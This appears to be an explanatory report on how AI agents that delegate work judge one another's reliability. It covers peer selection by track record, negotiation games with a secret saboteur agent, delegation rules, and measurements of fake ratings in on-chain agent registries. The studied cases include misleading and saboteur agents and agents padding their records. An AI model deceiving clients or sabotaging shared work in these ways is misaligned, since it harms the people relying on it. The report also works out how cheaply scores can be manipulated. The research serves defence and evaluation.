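Reputation made little difference when every agent was honest, but it kept scores from collapsing when most were not. However, with three misleading agents out of five, a client would have done just as well by answering the questions itself, since a single agent working alone step by step also scored 83.0%. The same model produced and checked the answers, so it was competent to judge them, but the exporter's program hires a translator because it lacks that competence.

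### Choosing by the record alone

In *Σ-Mem*, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) tested a central model that chooses among answers from other models, called peers. One peer was strong in mathematics, another in answering questions from retrieved documents and a third in programming. Σ-Mem records when each peer was right and uses that record to adjust the central model's internal calculations as it judges the peers' answers.

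The record describes each task by a direction φ, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, so that similar tasks point in similar directions. For each peer it keeps a table M. After learning whether the peer's answer was correct, it replaces M with

γM + ηcφφᵀ

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, γ is a forgetting factor, and η sets the weight of new evidence. For a new task with direction ψ, the peer's score is ψᵀMψ. Apart from forgetting, each past result counts in proportion to (ψ·φ)², the square of its task's similarity to the new one. A result from the same kind of task counts fully, one with a similarity of 0.5 counts a quarter as much, and one from an unrelated task doesn't count. A separate table records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, because agreement between peers that make the same mistakes is weak evidence.

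The researchers compared five central models with and without Σ-Mem, using the same three peers. In the test where the peers' relative reliability changed most, Σ-Mem raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46% to 71% and that of the other four by 3 to 12 points. But when half of the past evidence supported the old pattern of reliability and half the new one, four of the five models scored 2 to 4 points lower with Σ-Mem than without it.

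Σ-Mem can also choose a peer by the peer's past record, before seeing any answers. This method was 60.7% accurate on six benchmarks outside the subjects used for training. The central models scored between 56.0% and 60.0% when they read the answers and chose without the record, and always using the best single peer scored 57.5%. Choosing by record can therefore work better than judging the answers, at least for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

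These results depend on finding out afterwards which peers were right. When Feng and colleagues withheld some of this feedback, accuracy fell. The exporter's program gets little feedback unless the customer in Kraków writes back.

### Identifying a saboteur without outvoting it

A model may also correctly identify an untrustworthy agent and still make poor use of that information. In Sarker and colleagues' five-agent negotiation games, the four honest agents could usually identify the one secretly trying to prevent a deal. A deal needed only four votes, and every game had a possible deal that was acceptable to all four honest agents, so they could always have outvoted the saboteur.

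No group reached significantly more agreements with trust scores alone than the same model did without them. The researchers then added instructions on how to use the scores when proposing deals and voting. The table gives the results for Grok 4.1 Fast with beta scores, in games with one hard bargainer and three more flexible honest agents.

| What the honest agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
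|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 35.5% |
| The scores formed in the "scores only" games, plus instructions | 66.0% |
| Scores and instructions from the start | 68.5% |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5% |

The second and third rows use the same scores, but the third adds instructions, which raised agreement by about 30 points. Without the instructions, then, the agents had useful information but did not use it well. The instructions alone do not explain the gain, because they worked less well with fixed or random scores.

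The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. Some agents trusted the proposer but rejected the deal anyway, hoping for better terms later. If the saboteur also rejected it, the deal failed. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and wrongly concluded that the deal was already lost. When given instructions, hard bargainers rejected fewer deals that met their own minimum terms.

Grok gained up to 23 points over having no scores, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at most 16 despite forming more accurate opinions. Both models gained less when two of the honest agents were hard bargainers. How the agents calculated trust mattered less. A beta formula applied to the model's reports of good and bad behaviour worked about as well as letting the model choose its own criteria.

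It therefore seems safer for the exporter's program to apply the trust threshold in ordinary software than to show the model a score and hope the model acts on it. In RAPS, the score directly affects who receives the work. The negotiators, by contrast, had to work out what a low score implied and could not exclude the saboteur from the talks.

### Google DeepMind's proposals for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Google DeepMind published in February 2026, proposes rules for agents that hand work to one another. The client sets a separate trust threshold for each task, so a translator might qualify for a product leaflet but not for a contract. The framework would set stricter conditions for tasks that are critical or hard to reverse. It also advises clients to consider a provider's current state as well as its reputation, including its workload and whether it plans to pass the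 job to someone else.

According to the framework, an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose one translator takes only one-page letters and succeeds 98% of the time, while another takes contracts and succeeds 85% of the time. A single score ranks the first translator higher. But if the average translator succeeds with 99% of letters and 70% of contracts, the first is slightly below average at letters and the second is well above average at contracts. The framework replaces the single score with signed credentials for particular skills. Comparing each result with the usual success rate for that kind of task would also help.

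Before handing over a task, the client should know how it will check the result. If the result is too complex, costly or subjective to check, the framework advises dividing the task into smaller parts until the client can check each one. For the contract, software could check names, dates and sums of money. But dividing the legal text into sentences would not let the program judge the Polish, and might hide errors that appear only when the clauses are read together. The exporter would still need an outside auditor for this part, which the framework also allows.

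If the translator hires a subcontractor, the exporter's program may have no way to monitor the subcontractor directly. The framework requires the translator to check the subcontractor's work and send the exporter a signed report. The exporter then has to judge how well the translator checks other people's work, which is a different skill from translating. The translator remains liable to the exporter if the subcontractor fails.

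The framework would also cancel an agent's access to data and tools automatically if its reputation suddenly fell. This could limit the damage from an agent that an attacker has taken over, but it would also strengthen another threat the framework lists, false complaints against competitors. A competitor might stop the translator's work on every current order by briefly lowering its score. Restricting the translator to low-risk tasks while someone checks the complaints would give the competitor less to gain.

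## What do open registries of AI agents show about reputation in practice?

The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) keep no record of how an agent has behaved. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) point out in *ERC-8004* that A2A assumes the agents using it already trust each other.

The proposed standard adds a public list of agents and of what clients report about them. Anyone can register an agent or rate one without permission. The standard has been live since 29 January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain. Many independent computers keep identical copies of this ledger, so no single operator can alter it. Each of the standard's registries is a smart contract, a program on the ledger that anyone can call for a small fee.

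### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, a digital certificate of ownership. The token links to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where clients can reach its services. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, warns that an owner can sell the token and the agent's reputation with it. A bad translator could therefore buy a good record.

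In the reputation registry, any blockchain account can rate any agent except one that it owns or operates. A feedback record holds the agent's number, the rater's account address, a positive or negative value, and up to two tags for what the value measures. For example, the exporter's program could give its translator a 90 with the tag "quality". It could also link to a file with proof of payment and add a digital fingerprint of the file, so that any later change can be detected. Raters can withdraw a rating, but the record stays visible.

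The validation registry lets an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work and publish a result from 0 to 100. According to Singh, the developers had withdrawn this registry for rework by September 2026, while the other two were running on more than twenty networks.

The standard doesn't specify which raters to believe, what the tags mean or how to turn ratings into a score. Its designers expect competing services to make these choices using the same public data. The built-in summary only averages ratings from raters the client names.

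Earlier versions were stricter. In the first draft, a provider had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. A later revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version now in use has neither rule. Authorisation kept out false complaints from strangers, but a provider could refuse to authorise a client it meant to cheat, or authorise fake clients of its own. Without it, any cheated client can complain, but strangers can also make false complaints.

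### What the first measurements found

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, the three busiest blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
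| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum and over a third of those on Base had no file, while most on BSC had a valid file that listed no service. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the registrations. Platforms also register agents for their users, so a few owners don't necessarily run most of the agents. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

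The researchers counted a service in the second row as live if a valid file declared it, but many declared services may not work. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a page from a commercial tracker of agent markets, reports that only 369 of 2,520 hosts returned a successful response in a test on 2 December 2026. Another 387 returned something else, such as an error or possibly a demand for payment.

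The ratings are hard to compare because the registry doesn't fix a scale. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples in which a stored value of 560 means either a response time of 560 milliseconds or revenue of $560. Tags are meant to distinguish such measures, but raters use the same tag in different ways. Some Ethereum ratings tagged "review" seem to run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. If one satisfied client gives a translation agent 5 out of 5, another gives it 90 out of 100, and a third enters 1 to confirm that it was reachable, the plain average is 32.

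Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the rater had used the agent. Honest clients may leave such evidence out, so the researchers also checked whether the raters on Base had made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The rest may have used free services or paid in some other way, but other clients cannot tell them from raters that never used the agent.

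### Why a plain average fails

Suppose four honest clients give a translator 80, 84, 86 and 90, an average of 85, and other clients hire only translators with at least 90. The registry accepts almost any number, so a single rating of 110 is enough to raise the average to 90. In general, moving the average of n ratings from m to τ takes one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

This also works downwards, and one rating of −340 would reduce the translator's average to zero.

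The registry could prevent this by rejecting values above a maximum, vₘₐₓ, but an attacker could still submit several top ratings. After k of them, the average is (nm + k·vₘₐₓ)/(n + k). It reaches τ when k is at least

n(τ − m) / (vₘₐₓ − τ)

If the maximum rating is 100, the translator needs two top ratings (4 × 5/10). Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to tags that seem to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

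Using the median instead of the average stops a single extreme rating from dominating, but it gives little protection when ratings are cheap. In the example, it raises the number of top ratings needed from two to three. Once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, the attacker can set the median to any rating they choose.

The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Even an agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 85 could therefore raise its average to 90 on Base with 500 top ratings, which would cost about $1.35. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments the researchers could attribute to it, 259 times the cost of one rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap compared with the money at stake, although that amount was also tiny. The researchers did not establish whether anyone had lost money because of a manipulated score.

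### How the researchers identified coordinated raters

A new blockchain account can't pay its first fee until somebody sends it money. The researchers traced each rater's account to the one that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged several raters as a coordinated group if their funding traced back to the same origin, even if they were active on different blockchains.

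This rule can flag strangers as a group. It ignores money that comes from smart contracts, but exchanges usually pay their customers from ordinary accounts, so two customers of the same exchange could appear to share a funder. A platform that pays its users' first fees from an ordinary account would also make them look like one group. The rule can also miss attackers, such as those who fund each account through a different exchange. Zhang and colleagues, who designed AgentValve, more cautiously call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns.

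Other evidence supports the rule for the largest groups, whose members rated long lists of agents with the same scores and tags. However, an honest service that scans agents automatically could also reuse scores and tags. On Base, one rater had rated the same agent 1,181 times. When agents still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, their scores typically fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9 on BSC, so the flagged raters on BSC were not generally inflating these scores.

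The larger effect was that most rated agents on BSC and Base had no ratings left. Even if the rule is wrong about many raters, all the ratings for the 4,310 rated agents on BSC came from 76 accounts.

### What the remedies would cost newcomers

The researchers' six recommendations would each make the ratings more reliable, but most would also make it harder for an honest newcomer to get started.

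| Recommendation | Likely cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|
| Hide agents that fail a standard test of whether they are active | Small, unless a temporary fault hides the newcomer from clients |
| Give each tag a fixed unit and range, with one standard tag for overall ratings | Small, but a new kind of service may have no suitable tag |
| Use a median or trimmed average, limit each rater's influence, and give more weight to scores from many raters | Praise from one loyal client counts for little |
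| Require proof of a payment or task, or at least mark the ratings that have it | Ratings from free trials count for less or nothing |
| Make influence more expensive through deposits or by weighting ratings by payment | Small customers count for little, and some may not risk a deposit |
| Group raters by funder or verified identity and limit each group's influence | Early clients that use the same exchange may count as one |

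Giving more weight to scores from many raters can hurt newcomers without stopping attackers. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to the standard, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight only once an agent has 1,024 ratings. An honest translation agent may need years to collect that many, but an attacker could post them for about $2.80 in fees on Base. The weight should therefore depend on the number of independent raters, so the system first has to identify which raters are independent.

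Proof of payment is probably the most useful of these changes, but a provider can send $10 from one of its accounts to another, keep the money and get a rating backed by a real payment. Weighting ratings by the amount paid doesn't help, because the provider can send itself $10,000 just as easily. AgentValve avoids this because payments within an attacker's own group don't increase the trust that honest agents extend to that group.

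Proof of payment can also cause trouble for companies that let a custodian hold their money. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread, one developer explains that the custodian then signs both the payment and the feedback, so the company's agent builds its history under the custodian's key and loses that history if the company changes custodian.

Some services already filter the ratings. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes a website that uses only values from 0 to 100 under approved tags and penalises ratings from accounts with little history. This penalty disadvantages a new agent whose first clients are also new. The site also lowers an agent's reliability score if raters often withdraw their ratings. A competitor could apparently exploit this by repeatedly posting and withdrawing ratings of the agent.

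### Counts since May

Published totals for the registry differ widely. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains in May, while Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 by October. ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid* shows 588,846 on 8 October. The tracker's count had reached 2,361,344 by early December.

These figures cover different dates and different numbers of networks, and an agent that registers on five networks counts five times. The tracker may also have started reading more networks, which ASPERN's *Open vaults by network, over time* gives as a possible reason for a sudden rise in one of its other charts. The same page shows 1,688,296 agent registrations on 31 October, nearly three times as many as on 8 October, and the cause of that rise is unclear.

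The new registrations don't seem to represent many new services. ASPERN's *Who issues the value in issue* reports that between 8 October and 19 November the total grew by about 1.2 million, but the number with a readable registration file grew by fewer than 9,000. The tracker now labels the second figure as files stored on the blockchain itself, so that figure may leave out agents that keep their file on an ordinary website.

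The number of ratings has grown, but a few accounts still write a large share of them. In early December, ASPERN had read 912,753 ratings, and ten accounts had written 34% of them. Of the 236,855 rated agents, 92% had only one rater, so no method of averaging can make their scores more reliable than that rater.

### Curated registries

A curated registry admits only providers that its operator has checked, so a newcomer needs approval before it can win any orders. The operator can accept ratings only from paying customers and delete fake ratings, but it could also delete honest complaints.

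An open registry often ends up with a kind of curator too, because a client that relies on a website's score also relies on its filters. But if the filters are bad, a competing service can calculate better scores from the same ratings. In a curated registry, outsiders may never see the ratings that the operator removed.

Open systems can also check who is behind an entry. The *ARD Specification*, a protocol for finding agents and tools, has rules for verifying publishers. According to Chain.Love's *erc-8004-contracts*, a provider in ERC-8004 can prove that it controls its web address by placing a file there. This stops a stranger from posing as a well-known translation firm. Users learn much less from the check about an unknown firm, because a new web address costs only a few dollars.

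### Separate records for each kind of work

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose giving agents a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task, which also records how thoroughly each result was checked. In their example, a client needs an audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. The second agent ranks higher on the security cards, although the first would have a higher overall score. The first agent could still be considered if it put down a larger deposit.

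The proposal ranks an expert review above an automated test but doesn't specify their relative weights. A hundred automated tests would be worth 50 reviews if each test counted half as much as a review, but only five if it counted a twentieth as much. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with cold starts and collusion between agents and reviewers. They have not tested the design. Expert reviews are also expensive, and a newcomer would need a good number of them before its card was informative.

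### Proof instead of ratings

For some claims, a provider can supply proof, so the client doesn't need ratings. Singh describes three methods that validators could use:

- Other parties run the task again and lose a deposit if they report the result dishonestly.
- Special hardware certifies which program ran.
- A cryptographic proof shows that a particular model produced the output.

In the standard's discussion thread, AgentChain's developers propose checking only the disputed step of a task, because repeating the whole task can take a lot of computation. The two sides divide the computation into eight parts, find the part where their results diverge, and repeat the process within that part. Eleven rounds can narrow four billion steps down to one, which the blockchain can check. The side that was wrong loses its deposit. The method works only if the computation gives the same result every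 time, but a language model often words a translation differently on each run unless the provider fixes its settings.

A client may also not want to depend on a single validator. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) describes ERC-8294, a draft that would let the client specify how many validators must check the work and how many independent operators they must come from. This would prevent one company from supplying all the validators, provided the system can tell which operators are independent.

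For the exporter, the most useful proof would be that the translator ran the strong model it had promised rather than the cheapest one available. This addresses hidden effort directly, and a newcomer could provide it with its first order. But it would show only which model produced the text, and even a strong model can get a clause of legal Polish wrong. According to Singh, cryptographic proofs of this kind are also currently the most expensive option.
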